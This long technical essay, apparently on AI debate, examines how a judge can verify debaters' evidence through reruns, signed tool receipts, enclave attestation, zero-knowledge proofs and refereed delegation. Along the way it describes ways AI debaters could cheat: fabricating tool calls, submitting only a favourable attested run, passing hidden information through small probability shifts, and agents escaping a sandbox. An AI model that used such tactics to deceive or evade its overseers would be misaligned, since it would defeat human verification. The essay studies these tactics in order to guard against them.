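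ARBITER had no opponent, and its judge system had advantages that a judge in a debate would usually lack. Each problem came with a reference solution. Experienced programmers wrote programs to check whether inputs were legal for all 39 USACO problems, and output checkers for the six problems with more than one correct answer. A scheduling library has no reference solution, and its documentation may not specify which dates are legal.

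ARBITER's acceptances also lacked the support that its rejections had. On the harder USACO problems, only 83% of the programs it accepted were correct.

### A server that answers in two fields

Checking for a crash requires no reference solution, because a program should not crash whatever the right answer is. In *Cheap to Hypothesize, Costly to Verify*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) set AI agents to find memory errors in 33 open-source projects and built a server to check the agents' claims. The agents could read the source code and build and run the projects themselves, but a flaw counted only if the server confirmed it.

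The agent sends the server an input file. The server copies it into a fresh container with no network, a memory limit and a time limit, and runs the project on it. The developers of the test set have built the project with sanitizers, checks that stop a program and print a report when it makes an error such as reading past the end of a block of memory. For each task, the researchers fixed the exact version of the source code and the fingerprint of the container image in advance.

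The server returns a true-or-false field for whether the input triggered a failure and a count of the different crashes the agent has found so far. To tell crashes apart, the server compares the sanitizer, the type of error and the three most recent function calls, after removing details such as memory addresses. When the session ends, a separate program replays every saved input, and only those that cause a crash again count towards the score.

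Short answers from the harness reveal little about it to a dishonest debater, and ARBITER received no answer at all. But a defender needs the recipe and the output, not just the word "true", to argue that a crash came from an unfair setting. A debate would therefore have to disclose more than either system allows, although the judge could still keep the harness's internal workings private.

### The AI Cyber Challenge

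DARPA, the US defence research agency, used reruns to score its AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC), a contest with prize money. In the 2025 final, automatic systems from seven teams spent about 143 hours looking for security flaws in real C and Java projects. To claim a flaw, a system had to submit a "proof of vulnerability". AIxCC's *AFC Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025) required the input meant to trigger the flaw, the name of the challenge, the build options, and the name of the entry program that passes the input to the project. It did not require a log or an explanation.

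The organisers checked that each submission was complete and then tried to reproduce the crash with their own tools. If they could not reproduce it reliably, they rejected the submission. They could also audit results after the round, including by human review. A crash earned nothing if it showed a problem in the entry program rather than the project, which resembles a leap-day test that fails because of a mistake in the test itself.

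A proof that did not reproduce also reduced the team's score. The organisers multiplied the score for each challenge by 1 − (1 − r)⁴, where r is the share of a team's counted submissions that were accurate. Teams lost almost none of their score at r = 0.9, about 6% at r = 0.5, and about 13% at r = 0.4. Repeated proofs of the same flaw did not affect r.

Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) found in *SoK* that most teams had more than 80% of their proofs confirmed, but one team, Theori, had 61.8%. Its failures came mostly in bursts on a few challenges. Theori lost 16.3 points and second place to penalties for inaccurate submissions of all kinds. The teams had little to gain from inventing a proof because they knew that the organisers would rerun every one, so the rejected proofs were probably mistakes or hopeful guesses. This suggests that a judge needs to rerun evidence even from honest debaters.

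Some systems made the opposite mistake and threw away valid proofs because their own checks differed from the organisers'. One planted flaw caused a crash only on the second execution. The organisers ran each proof 100 times by default, but some systems ran their proof once, saw no crash and discarded it. Another flaw appeared only with a particular sanitizer. Several teams had included that sanitizer, but only one handled the flaw correctly. These cases suggest that the judge should let both debaters test their packages on a copy of the harness before submitting them. The first case also shows that starting every execution from a clean state can hide a failure that depends on what an earlier execution left behind.

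The organisers also tested each team's patches against the other teams' proofs. A patch earned points only if it stopped every crash that any team had found for that flaw, so one input from an opponent could be enough to show that it was wrong. This is probably the closest the contest came to a debate. Automatic checks still missed many bad patches. In a separate experiment, Zhang, Park and colleagues had two coding agents repair the planted flaws. Among patches that passed every automatic check, human reviewers found that 20 of 53 from one agent and 26 of 57 from the other were wrong. Some had stopped the crash without fixing its cause.

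### What rerunning costs

Rerunning a test can take much less time than developing it, which helps a judge that was chosen for being weak and cheap to run and may not have the resources to rerun everything. When Zhang, Zhang and colleagues examined 300 searches by an AI agent, checking a suspected flaw took 11.1 times as long as thinking of it, and the agent abandoned 63% of the checks it began. But that was the searching agent's time, and it included tracing how data moved through the project and constructing an input that would cause a crash. Once the agent had an input, the server needed only about 10 to 30 seconds to test it.

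The AIxCC study shows a similar gap. Zhang, Park and colleagues ran a program that searches for flaws by trying huge numbers of automatically generated inputs. It found 34 of the 63 planted flaws in 8,906 hours of processor time, or about 260 hours per flaw. The finalists' systems spent an average of $152 per task, according to MeriTalk. Under the protocol, the challenger bears this expense and the judge pays only for the replay.

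Building the disputed program can take longer than running the test. Build times in AIxCC ranged from 16 seconds to just over eight minutes, and the files for one project, Wireshark, needed about a terabyte of disk space. But the judge decides at the start which program to use, so it can build that program once and use a clean copy for every package.

A debater could still overwhelm the judge with packages. After a failure in its system, one AIxCC team sent more than 1,200 proofs of a single flaw. At 10 to 30 seconds each, rerunning that many would take a judge three to ten hours. The judge can limit the number of packages from each side and deduct points for those that do not reproduce. AIxCC's penalty would probably be too mild, since a debater whose submissions failed half the time would lose only 6%.

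A defender who wrote the program could also make the challenger's search for flaws harder. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues tested this by adding code that looked dangerous but that no input could reach. Proving that it was unreachable required solving a hard mathematical problem, unless one had the secret used to construct it. With five such decoys in each program, agents confirmed 38.7% to 60.4% fewer real flaws. One model that was warned about decoys still confirmed 37.2% fewer than it did with the same warning and no decoys. The decoys could not cause false confirmations by the server, because they never crashed. In a debate, though, they might leave an honest challenger with no package to submit, and the judge might wrongly conclude that the program was sound.

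Setting up the harness may be the largest part of the judge's work. Somebody has to decide which inputs are legal, make old software build, and check that the harness detects each kind of failure. The protocol is therefore easier to justify when many debates concern the same program, or when one wrong verdict would have serious consequences.

### Dangerous code, long runs and special hardware

Running a debater's code is risky because the debater is trying to win. In July 2026, for example, AI agents in an internal evaluation escaped their sandbox and reached the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The judge can reduce the risk by accepting data instead of code. An AIxCC proof supplied an input to an entry program that was already part of the challenge. In the leap-day debate, the challenger could submit two dates, and the judge could insert them into its own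 test. The judge would still need a sandbox, because it would have to run the disputed library, which the defender may have written.

Long runs are harder to deal with, but the challenger can often find a smaller example of the same failure, and the judge can reasonably ask for one. Of the legal inputs from ARBITER, 66% to 89%, depending on the set of programs, were smaller than a kilobyte. But 7% to 24% were at least a megabyte, and some failures appear only at full scale.

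If the dispute is about speed, the judge does not have to wait for the run to finish. The loop with 40 billion steps failed by exceeding the time limit. The judge must announce in advance that a timeout counts as a failure, because harnesses differ on this. The server that Zhang, Zhang and colleagues built does not count a timeout alone as a failure. A time limit does not help when the dispute is about the final number from a three-week simulation.

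Some failures also need hardware the judge does not own. AIxCC avoided this problem by accepting proofs for only one type of processor. A debate could do the same for a scheduling library, which should give the same date on any ordinary computer. But if the claim is that a program fails only on a particular cluster of AI chips, the judge must get access to such a cluster or rely on evidence from a run it did not perform.

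## Trusting a signed record of the run

The judge may be unable to carry out a run because it takes weeks or needs special hardware, or because a company refuses to hand over the program that the debate is about. On the third view, the judge can still accept the result if it comes with a record that the debater could not have forged.

A digital signature is a number computed from a message and a secret key. If anybody changes the message, the signature no longer matches. A signed log helps the judge only if the debater doesn't have the key, since a debater who has it can sign an invented log as easily as a real one. The recorder must also be in place before the run starts, because nobody can make a trustworthy record of an unobserved run afterwards.

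There are several ways to keep the key from the debater. The methods with the least overhead rely on whoever operates the debater's software, stronger ones rely on a processor's manufacturer, and the strongest rely almost entirely on mathematics.

### Receipts for tool calls

To run a test, an AI model writes a request, and the software around it, called the runtime, runs the command and returns the output. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) describes a runtime that signs a receipt for every request.

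Each receipt contains an identifier, the tool's name, hashes of the input and raw output, the number of results, some facts extracted from the output, the time and the duration. For the leap-day test, the extracted facts would include the date the library returned. The runtime signs each receipt with a key that the model never sees. If the challenger cites a run that never happened, there will be no matching receipt, and if it reports 1 March when the library returned 28 February, the receipt will show the correct date.

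In the published formula, the signature covers only the identifier, the tool's name, the two hashes and the time. Basu writes that changing the number of results would invalidate the signature, but the formula does not include that number. A judge could recompute the number of results and the extracted facts from the raw output, if somebody kept it.

Basu tested the system on 1,800 constructed scenarios, 1,200 of them with a planted falsehood. It caught 94.2% of the 200 fabricated tool calls and 87.6% of the misreported counts, and it wrongly flagged 4% of the honest responses. The checks added about 12 milliseconds per response. Basu made the falsehoods by editing correct responses, for example by inserting a reference to a nonexistent tool call, and real models may produce subtler ones.

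Part of the system also relies on the model's cooperation. The model must label each claim as tool output, inference or something else, and a debater trained to win could label a guess as tool output. Basu acknowledges this, but points out that the check for missing receipts does not use the labels. The protection against invented runs should therefore still work in a debate, even if the rest does not.

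If one organisation runs both debaters, it already controls their runtime, so a receipt gives the judge most of what a rerun would, with almost no overhead. An outsider gets less from a receipt because Basu's type of signature uses the same key for signing and checking, so anyone able to check a receipt could also forge one. A public-key signature avoids this, because anyone can check it but only the holder of a private key can produce it. Receipts are unavailable when an agent works inside a system that the runtime does not control. Basu then falls back on other checks, including repeating the computation.

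A genuine receipt can also be cited for the wrong claim. The challenger might run the leap-day test on last month's version of the library and cite the receipt in a debate about today's. *Actions with Receipts* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 1,280 similar substitutions in the records of agents that answer questions from documents. When the citation and the log of the run were separate records, checks caught only 18% of attempts to attach them to a different claim. Giving both records the same run number raised this to 23%. Computing one hash over the claim, its evidence, the log and the version of the source together caught 99% of those attempts and 1,275 of the 1,280 substitutions overall.

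Rechecking one of these stored records took 1.31 milliseconds, while the researchers' separate rerun took 16.88 seconds. The researchers assume that the recorder is honest, and they treat whether a record is intact and whether it supports the claim as separate questions. Their simplest test of support, which mostly counts shared words, accepted all 16 claims designed to fool it, although every record was intact.

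### Chained hashes and public logs

A provenance record lists the many inputs used to build and test a library in a standard form. An in-toto statement identifies a file by its hash and attaches a claim to it, such as how it was built or which tests it passed. SLSA, an industry specification for software supply chains, defines what such a claim should contain when it describes a build, including what the user requested and which inputs the build actually fetched.

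*Kettle* (Arko and Asad, 2026) explains that SLSA also grades how hard a record is to forge. At level 1 the record only has to exist, and it is trivial to forge. At level 2 a hosted build service signs it. At level 3 the service also isolates builds from each other and keeps the signing key away from user-defined steps. A judge would need level 3, because a challenger's test is a user-defined step.

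A recorder can commit to a long list of inputs with a single value, by means of a hash chain. It starts from a fixed value and repeats one operation for each item:

new value = hash(old value, next item)

A toy hash shows the effect. It multiplies the old value by 7, adds the next item's number, and keeps the last two digits. Suppose the operating system is number 12, the date library is 35, and the leap-day test is 48. Starting from 0, the first value is 12. The second is 12 × 7 + 35 = 119, which leaves 19. The third is 19 × 7 + 48 = 181, which leaves 81.

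If the challenger swaps in a faulty date library with the number 36, the second value becomes 20 and the third becomes 88. A judge who expected 81 knows that something has changed, though not what. The order matters too, since loading the date library before the operating system gives 47.

The challenger could easily cheat the toy version by swapping the library and then changing the test's number from 48 to 41, which brings the final value back to 81. Nobody knows a practical way to find such an offsetting change with a real hash like SHA-256.

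A hash chain does not stop the signer from issuing two conflicting records or quietly withdrawing one. To guard against this, the signer can publish its records in an append-only log. The log's software builds a Merkle tree by hashing the entries in pairs, then hashing the results in pairs, until a single value remains. To prove that an entry is in a log of eight, the operator supplies three other hashes, which anyone can combine with the entry to recompute the final value. For a log of a million entries, the proof needs only about 20 hashes. A similar proof shows that today's log contains everything in yesterday's, unaltered.

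The operator could still show different logs to different people. *Attestable Builds* (Hugenroth, Lins and colleagues, 2025) therefore relies on independent witnesses who track the log, and cites Sigstore, a service for signing software, as an established example of such infrastructure. The witnesses can confirm that nobody altered an entry, but not that it was true when the signer submitted it.

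### Attestation from a hardware enclave

Anyone with full control of an ordinary machine can copy its signing key, or change a result before the machine signs it. A hardware enclave is meant to prevent this, even when that person is the machine's administrator. The processor encrypts the enclave's memory and stops the rest of the machine, including the operating system, from reading or changing it. Older designs such as Intel SGX protect a single process, while AMD SEV-SNP and Intel TDX protect a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. The newer designs can therefore run ordinary software with few changes.

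To produce an attestation, the hardware first hashes the software it loads into the enclave, often with a hash chain like the one above. The result is called the measurement. The hardware then signs the measurement, together with a small amount of data from the enclave, using a key that is supposed never to leave the hardware. The judge checks that the manufacturer vouches for the key and that the measurement matches the value expected for the software the judge trusts.

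The attestation is tied to a result by data from the enclave, for which AMD and Intel processors allow 64 bytes. Kettle, the build system that Arko and Asad describe, uses half of these bytes for a hash of the provenance record and half for a nonce, a number the requester chooses for one run so that nobody can pass off an old attestation as new. If the challenger changed the returned date in the record, the record's hash would no longer match the one the hardware signed.

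The measurement covers only the software present when the enclave starts, so it does not show that this software is still intact after the enclave has run a debater's code.

### Attested builds

Hugenroth and colleagues deal with this problem by placing a sandbox inside the enclave. They wanted to show that a program came from particular source code, even if somebody untrusted runs the machine that built it.

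Each build begins in a fresh enclave with a publicly known measurement. A small trusted program starts the sandbox, which downloads the source code and reports its hash. The trusted program accepts this hash only once, before any of the project's own code runs, so the project's code cannot change it later. The build then runs in the sandbox, which reports a hash of the finished program. The hardware signs the enclave's measurement and both hashes, and the system publishes the signed attestation in a log.

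Starting the enclave took about 42 seconds. Across eleven projects, the work itself took 14% longer than on an ordinary server with a sandbox, or 62% longer with a hardened sandbox that intercepts every request to the operating system. The compiler Clang, for instance, took 54 minutes on the ordinary server, 63 minutes in the enclave and 79 minutes with the hardened sandbox. These overheads would matter little for a simulation that takes weeks.

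The researchers point out that the same method can attest to test results. However, while anyone who receives a program can hash it and compare the result with the attestation, nobody can check the word "FAILED" that way. As in the judge's own harness, the trusted program would have to make the comparison with the expected date, outside the sandbox.

Kettle, described in a paper by its makers, Arko and Asad, works similarly. It requires a hash for every dependency and runs each build in a new virtual machine protected by the processor. It does not yet have an inner sandbox, so a project's code shares the virtual machine with the software that writes the provenance record. That may be acceptable for developers who want an honest record of their own work, but it is a serious weakness if the code comes from a challenger who wants a false one. The paper includes no measurements of Kettle's overhead.

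### Attested AI evaluations

An enclave can also let a judge rely on a test of something the judge is not allowed to see. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) considers a developer who will not release a model and an auditor who will not release the test questions. Each checks the enclave's attestation, then sends material that only the enclave can decrypt. The enclave runs the tests, and the hardware signs an attestation that links hashes of the model, the test code and the questions to a single overall result.

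The prototype used a version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, compressed to fit in the enclave's memory. The researchers ran 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks on four setups.

| Set-up | Tokens per second | Cost per 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Enclave, 4 processor cores | 1.84 | $5.80 |
| No enclave, 4 processor cores | 2.04 | $2.61 |
| No enclave, 8 processor cores | 3.54 | $3.01 |
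| No enclave, GPU, uncompressed model | 202 | $0.12 |

The enclave made the run only about 10% slower than the same number of cores without one, but it cost 2.2 times as much, mainly because it needed a larger machine. The paper puts the cost at 21.7 times that of a GPU, the type of chip that normally runs such models, but this figure matches the run without an enclave. By the prices in the paper's table, the enclave cost about 48 times as much as the GPU. Schnabl and colleagues expected a version built on GPUs with enclave support to reduce the overhead to perhaps five times.

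According to the paper, such GPUs could not be combined into one enclave in 2025, so an enclave could not have been used to settle a dispute about a failure on a cluster. Memory limits can also mean that the evidence comes from a compressed version of the model under debate. The compressed model scored 51.4% on a test of general knowledge, against 58.9% for the uncompressed one, partly because its context was shorter. The enclave can attest that it made the compressed model from the original, but not that the two behave alike, so a failure of the compressed model may not be a failure of the original.

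### Linking a measurement to source code

To check an attestation, the judge needs to know which measurement to expect. A matching measurement shows that the enclave loaded a particular program, but the measurement is only a hash and does not reveal what the program does. Somebody has to read the source code, build it and confirm that the build produces the same measurement. This works only if the build is reproducible, meaning that the same source and tools always give exactly the same output. Meta's engineers face this problem with WhatsApp's enclave. In *Bitwise-Reproducible Kernel Builds for the WhatsApp TEE*, a proposal for a conference talk, Lilly (2026) argues that a measurement is meaningful only if others can reproduce the expected value.

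Few deployments meet this condition. *They don't care about this* (Wilde, Gutfleisch and colleagues, September 2026) reported that 91% of 115 deployments of software in enclaves were not reproducible. Of the 115, 88 lacked public source code, a reference measurement to compare a build with, or both. The researchers built 25 of the remaining 27. Seven gave the right measurement when the researchers followed the public instructions, and three more did so after the developers supplied missing information.

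The missing information was sometimes trivial: the researchers got the right measurement for Microsoft's Confidential Consortium Framework once they knew the name of the folder in which the developers had built it. Other obstacles were part of the design. The SGX version of Secret Network, a blockchain platform that promises private contracts, included a signature that only the developers could make, so outsiders could read the source code but could not confirm that the enclave ran it. The researchers never obtained a match in 17 cases, and in 11 of those they did not learn why.

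Wilde and colleagues also interviewed 12 developers of SGX software, and only one described reproducibility as a priority. Their sample of 115 deployments leans towards older technology, since 95 used SGX. About a quarter were academic prototypes, but even among the other 84, only 12% were reproducible. Newer versions of both the Microsoft framework and Secret Network for AMD processors were reproducible from public instructions, so the situation may be improving.

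If nobody can link a measurement to source code, the judge has to take the developer's word for what the enclave does. A challenger could load a program that always reports 1 March and get a valid attestation for it. The organisers can avoid this by publishing one reproducible enclave image and accepting attestations only from that image. A debater's evidence package would then be input to a known program. The disputed library would not need a reproducible build, because the trusted program inside the enclave could build it and record the hashes.

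### Attacks on the hardware

An attestation is also worthless if somebody extracts the key that signs it. *Attestable Audit* (Imamura, 2026) describes TEE.fail, an attack in which researchers used equipment costing less than $1,000 to recover the attestation keys of current enclaves, by placing a device between the processor and its memory. An attacker with such a key can sign a report for any program and any result, including a run that never took place.

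Hugenroth and colleagues argued for attested builds on the grounds that changing a result is harder than stealing a secret, because the attacker must interfere while the build is running. A stolen key weakens this argument because it lets the attacker write the forgery afterwards. Their design responds to a broken enclave by revoking every attestation from the affected machines and repeating the work on newer hardware. But somebody has to discover the theft first, and the judge may lack the resources to repeat the work.

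Manufacturers generally fix known flaws through firmware updates, according to Hugenroth and colleagues. Attestations include the firmware version, so a judge can reject any from a machine with outdated firmware. This check does not stop a forger who has a key from an up-to-date machine. Arko and Asad's threat model for Kettle excludes attacks that require physical access to the machine.

Imamura advises keeping the machine away from anyone with a reason to cheat, and suggests a cloud provider as a neutral host. In a debate, this rules out machines that either debater's developer can physically access. For reproducible builds, Hugenroth and colleagues also suggest repeating the work in enclaves from different manufacturers, so that the judge needs only one of them to be sound. This would suit the leap-day test, because every enclave should return the same date, but it multiplies the computation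 needed for a long run.

Once a neutral host is available, the judge may not need an enclave, because the host could run the test on an ordinary server and sign the result. An enclave still protects against a dishonest administrator or an intruder who gets into the host's software, and it can keep a company's program secret from the host. If neither protection matters much, the ordinary server is simpler.

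### Proofs without a trusted machine

A zero-knowledge proof of execution removes the need to trust any machine. The debater runs the program in a zero-knowledge virtual machine, software that translates every instruction and memory access into equations. The software then produces a proof that the equations hold, which shows that a particular program turned a particular input into a particular output. The proof is far smaller than the full record of the computation. Anyone can check it without repeating the run, provided the mathematics is sound and the software has no relevant bugs.

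"Zero-knowledge" refers to an optional feature that keeps parts of the computation secret. The main benefit for a judge is usually being able to check a long run quickly.

Ron and Monperrus (2026), in *Verifiable Provenance of Software Artifacts with Zero-Knowledge Compilation*, used this technique to prove that an agreed compiler had produced a given output from a given source file. The proof does not show that the compiler is free of bugs. They succeeded on 200 randomly generated C programs and 52 files from two cryptographic libraries. Verification failed every time they replaced the compiler, changed the source or output, or reused a proof for a different file.

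For the random programs, the median time to compile with a proof was 79 seconds, compared with 0.009 seconds normally, which is about 8,600 times as long. This ratio does not seem to shrink for larger programs. The slowest proof took 979 seconds, while the slowest ordinary compilation took less than 0.07 seconds. At the median ratio, a proof for a three-week simulation would take almost 500 years on the same hardware.

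Checking a proof took about 50 seconds, much longer than recompiling one of these small files. The checking time hardly increased with the size of the program, so a judge would save time on a long computation if producing the proof were practical. For now, proofs are practical mainly for short runs, which a judge can usually repeat unless the program is secret. If the owner of the scheduling library refused to release it, a proof could in principle establish which date the library returns without revealing its code, and that would be worth a minute or two of computing.

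Basu's more basic objection is that a model can correctly compute a false answer, and a proof would not reveal the mistake.

### The leap-day test with a valid signature

Suppose the challenger submits an attestation that the leap-day test returned 1 March. The signature is genuine, the measurement matches the organisers' public image, and the library's hash matches the version under debate. Unless somebody has broken the enclave, the run took place and the library returned that date.

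But the challenger chose the environment. Its recipe might set the date library to move nonexistent February dates forward to 1 March, while the scheduling library's documentation requires the default setting, which moves them back to 28 February. The enclave would apply the challenger's setting, and the hardware would sign an accurate record of that run.

SLSA separates the parameters that come from outside the build service from those that the service sets itself. Arko and Asad warn that a verifier must check the outside parameters because an attacker may have influenced them. In the leap-day debate, the judge would have several things to check.

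| Item in the signed record | What the judge compares it with | What may remain in dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Hash of the scheduling library | The hash recorded before the debate | Nothing, if they match |
| Hash of the date library | The versions that the documentation allows | Which version to use, if it allows several |
| Settings in the recipe | The settings that the documentation supports | Whether an undocumented setting is fair |
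| Nonce | The number that the judge issued | Whether the challenger made other runs with it |
| Returned date | The date that the test expects | Whether the test expects the right date |

A signed record of one run does not show whether there were others. Imamura notes that a developer could run many attested audits and disclose only the favourable ones. A challenger could do the same with an unreliable test. If the test fails by chance in 5% of runs, a challenger who runs it 20 times has a 64% chance of seeing at least one failure, and can submit only the attestation for that run. A nonce does not prevent this, because whoever controls the machine can start the enclave repeatedly with the same nonce. The enclave could instead encrypt each result so that only the judge can read it. The challenger would then have to choose which run to submit without knowing how it ended.

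Disputes over settings are harder to resolve after the run, because a judge who has only a signed record must ask for another run to see whether changing a setting changes the date. That may be impossible if the first run took three weeks or the hardware is no longer available. When a run would be hard to repeat, the debaters should therefore argue about the recipe before it begins. The challenger can propose a recipe, the defender can object to particular settings, and the judge can record the hash of the version it approves. The judge would then accept an attestation only if it contained that hash.

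## Rerunning only the step on which the debaters disagree

The judge can accept an attestation of a three-week simulation only if it trusts the processor's manufacturer, and rerunning the simulation would take three weeks of computing. Under the fourth view, the judge avoids both problems by relying on the debaters' opposition to each other. Each debater runs the whole simulation, and the judge executes only the first step on which their runs differ.

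Computer scientists call this refereed delegation of computation. *Practical delegation of computation using multiple servers* (Canetti, Riva and Rothblum, 2011) develops a version for a client who hires several cloud servers to run a program. The client gets the right answer as long as at least one server is honest, even if the client doesn't know which one. The paper's prototype, Quin, worked on ordinary Windows programs. In a debate, the debaters act as the servers and the judge acts as the client.

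### Searching for the disputed step

The method treats a computer as a machine that moves from one state to the next by executing one instruction at a time. A state is everything the machine holds at one moment, including its memory, disks and the values in its processor. A state may take up many gigabytes, so the debaters send the judge only its hash, which they compute by building a Merkle tree over the machine's whole memory.

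Suppose the debaters disagree about a run of eight steps. They accept the same state 0 but report different hashes for state 8. The judge asks both for the hash of state 4. The two hashes match, so the disagreement arises later, and the judge asks about state 6. Those hashes differ, so it asks about state 5. Those match, so the judge has found the disputed step, from state 5 to state 6, with three questions.

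Each question halves the range of steps in dispute, so finding the step on which the debaters disagree in a run of t steps takes about log₂ t rounds. The first two runs in the table are experiments from *Permissionless Refereed Tournaments* (Nehab and Teixeira, 2022).

| Run | Steps | Rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Test of a single processor instruction | 248 | 8 |
| Electricity billing program under Linux | 10.2 billion | 34 |
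| A run of a trillion steps | 10¹² | 40 |
| Three-week simulation at a billion steps per second | 1.8 × 10¹⁵ | 51 |

For the trillion-step run, the two debaters together send 80 hashes, which come to about 2.5 kilobytes.

The judge then executes the disputed step without the machine's full memory, which is possible because one instruction reads and writes only a few words of it. One of the debaters supplies those words, along with the neighbouring hashes needed to check them against the hash of the state both sides accepted. The judge makes this check, carries out the instruction, and computes the hash of the new state. If that hash matches the one this debater claimed, the debater wins. Otherwise, the opponent wins.

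Nehab and Teixeira give the referee's cost as

O(k log t + k log s)

where t is the number of steps, s is the amount of memory, and k is a security parameter, such as the size of a hash. The O means that the cost grows no faster than this expression, apart from a constant factor. The first term comes from the search and the second from checking the words of memory that the step uses. With a trillion steps and a billion words of memory, log t is about 40 and log s about 30, so the judge handles perhaps a few hundred hashes.

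The debaters do much more computation than the judge, O(t + ks log t). To produce the hashes the judge asks for, they may have to repeat half of the run, then a quarter, then an eighth, which adds up to nearly a second full run. They can avoid most of this by saving states along the way. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) calculates that with 20 saved states at each level of the search, a party repeats less than 6% of the run. For the three-week simulation, that is a little over a day.

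### Why one honest debater is enough

Suppose the challenger is honest and the defender is not. A deterministic machine that starts from a given state can go through only one sequence of states, and the challenger reports their true hashes. Any hash the defender agrees with must therefore be true. The search keeps an agreed state at the start of the disputed stretch and a disputed state at the end, so it finishes with a true state followed by a single step whose result the defender has misreported. When the judge executes that step, it gets the challenger's hash.

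A dishonest defender could avoid being caught only by finding a collision, meaning false memory contents with the same hash as the real ones, which a good hash function makes impractical. Lying about some states and then returning to the truth doesn't help either, because any step from an agreed state to a disputed one will expose a lie. The same argument protects an honest defender from a dishonest challenger, so the judge doesn't need to know in advance which one to trust.

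The argument fails if the machine is not deterministic, because then there is no single true sequence. It also requires both debaters to accept the same starting state. In the leap-day debate, that state includes the date library's settings, so the debaters must settle any dispute about the recipe before the search can begin. The honest debater must also dispute a false result and answer every question on time. In Nehab and Teixeira's proposed protocol, anyone who misses a deadline loses.

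### Doubly-efficient debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2024), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, prove a similar result for AI debate itself. The theory in the original debate proposal allowed the honest debater unlimited computing power, so an honest model might need to do an impossible amount of work to win. "Doubly efficient" means that the work is feasible for both the judge and the honest debater, even if the dishonest debater has unlimited computing power.

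In their simplest protocol, one debater writes out a transcript of the whole computation, and the other names one position in it that they claim is wrong. The judge reads only the earlier entries on which that position depends and checks that one step. The protocol needs no search for the mistake because the opponent points to it.

Some steps may be questions for a human. The theorem covers any yes-or-no problem that a program can decide in T steps, where each question to a human has length at most l. It states that there is a protocol in which the honest debater always wins, with these costs:

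- The honest debater's time is O(T log T), little more than it takes to solve the problem.
- The judge's time is O(l log T).
- The number of human judgements is O(1), meaning that it does not grow with the length of the computation.

This protocol uses cross-examination, in which the judge may read selected parts of the transcript and the participants may question copies of a debater that cannot communicate with each other. Without cross-examination, the debaters can use the halving search, but they send whole states instead of hashes. The judge's time then rises to O(S log T), where S is the memory the program uses. Hashes would reduce this time, but an opponent with unlimited computing power could find collisions.

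People often give different answers to the same question, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues also prove a version for uncertain judgements. In their example, a model reviews studies of caffeine and learning, and estimates a probability of 3/4 that a person would find a clear flaw in one of them. If the opponent disputes this, the judge asks a sample of people and compares their answers with the estimate. The number of answers needed grows with K², where K measures how far small errors in these probabilities can shift the final result. K is low for an average, but very high for whether an odd number of people said yes. The honest side wins with probability at least 3/5.

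The constants in this version are so large that, by the published formula, the judge would need almost 20 million answers to settle one dispute even when K is 1. The researchers' machine-checked proof uses different constants, but the theorem is better read as a result about how the required work grows than as a procedure to follow.

In the uncertain version, a debater can also pass the judge information about an unrelated matter. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) shows that a debater can do this by shifting its reported probabilities by amounts too small to make it lose the debate, and that the total can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. An ordinary program step has only one correct result, so a debater can't shift it in this way. But when several tests fail, the challenger can still choose which one to present, and that choice affects what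 else the judge learns.

### Many runs and one check

Some debates depend on a large number of short runs. The debaters might disagree about which of two date libraries makes fewer mistakes on 500 inputs. *Refereed Learning* (Canetti, Linder and Wagaman, 2026) describes how a judge can settle this by doing only one run itself. The judge asks both debaters for the result of each run and accepts the result if they agree. The first time they disagree, the judge does that run, finds out who is lying, and relies on the other debater from then on.

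This method suits cases where each check is expensive. The paper's example compares two models that predict how proteins interact, where checking a prediction may require a laboratory experiment. The proof assumes that one debater never gives a wrong answer, but real models make careless mistakes, and a single mistake could lead the judge to trust a dishonest debater on the remaining inputs. If disagreements are few and runs are short, the judge would do better to run every disputed input.

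The same paper has a protocol for checking totals, which would help against a challenger who generalises from one wrong date. Suppose the challenger claims that the library gives the wrong renewal date for 1,000 of the 36,525 possible start dates from 2000 to 2099, but it is wrong only for the 25 that fall on 29 February. The challenger must divide the dates into two halves and state how many errors each contains. If the total is false, at least one of these counts must be false, and the defender says which. The challenger then divides that half in the same way, and the process repeats until a single date remains, after at most 16 rounds. The judge runs the library on that date.

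The debaters still have to test every date. That is easy with 36,525 dates, but Canetti, Linder and Wagaman show that their general method for comparing models can require the debaters to do an exponential amount of work.

### Costs in working systems

Blockchains already use refereed delegation. A blockchain is a shared record kept by many computers, each of which repeats every computation, so computing on it is expensive. An optimistic rollup does the computation off the blockchain. Someone posts a result, and others have a set period, often a week, to challenge it. The result stands unless someone challenges it, in which case the two sides search for the disputed step and the blockchain executes it. *Specular* (Ye, Misra and colleagues, 2022) reports that such systems held several billion dollars.

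The electricity billing experiment shows more clearly how much time the method takes. The program computed the bills of 100 households, and one honest participant defended the correct result against 300 dishonest ones. Recording the hashes raised the running time from 109 seconds to 250 on one processor core, or to 163 on eight. Each match between two sides took about eight minutes on one core and four minutes on eight. A judge with an ordinary computer could have settled the question sooner by running the program again. The search is worthwhile only if the run is very long or the judge has very little computing power, as a blockchain does. The leap-day test takes a fraction of a second, so the search would be pointless there.

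Training a large AI model is a more suitable case. Arun and colleagues narrow the dispute to one training step and then to one operation within it, such as a matrix multiplication. The referee needs about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model. However, different chips can round the same sum differently, so the researchers had to write operations that give identical results on all of them. On an A100, a data-centre GPU, these operations slowed a one-billion-parameter version of Llama by 58% when answering and 67% when training. On a smaller GPU, the slowdowns were 218% and 374%.

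Two parties must each do the whole computation, so the total amount of computation at least doubles. Arun and colleagues put the total at less than ten times that of an ordinary run, compared with at least 10,000 times for a cryptographic proof. Their software works only for runs on a single GPU, so it could not settle a dispute about a failure on a cluster. Both debaters also need a full copy of the program. A company that refuses to release its program would have to trust the opposing debater with it, whereas an enclave could keep it secret.

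### When two honest runs differ

Ordinary test suites are often not deterministic, so two honest debaters can reach different states. The search might lead to an instruction that reads the clock. When the judge executed that instruction, it would get a different time from either debater, and the rules would require it to find that an honest debater had lied.

The usual solution is to make the run deterministic, as Nehab and Teixeira did by using a simulated computer cut off from the outside world. A test that needs the time or a server's reply can read it from a recording included in the agreed starting state.

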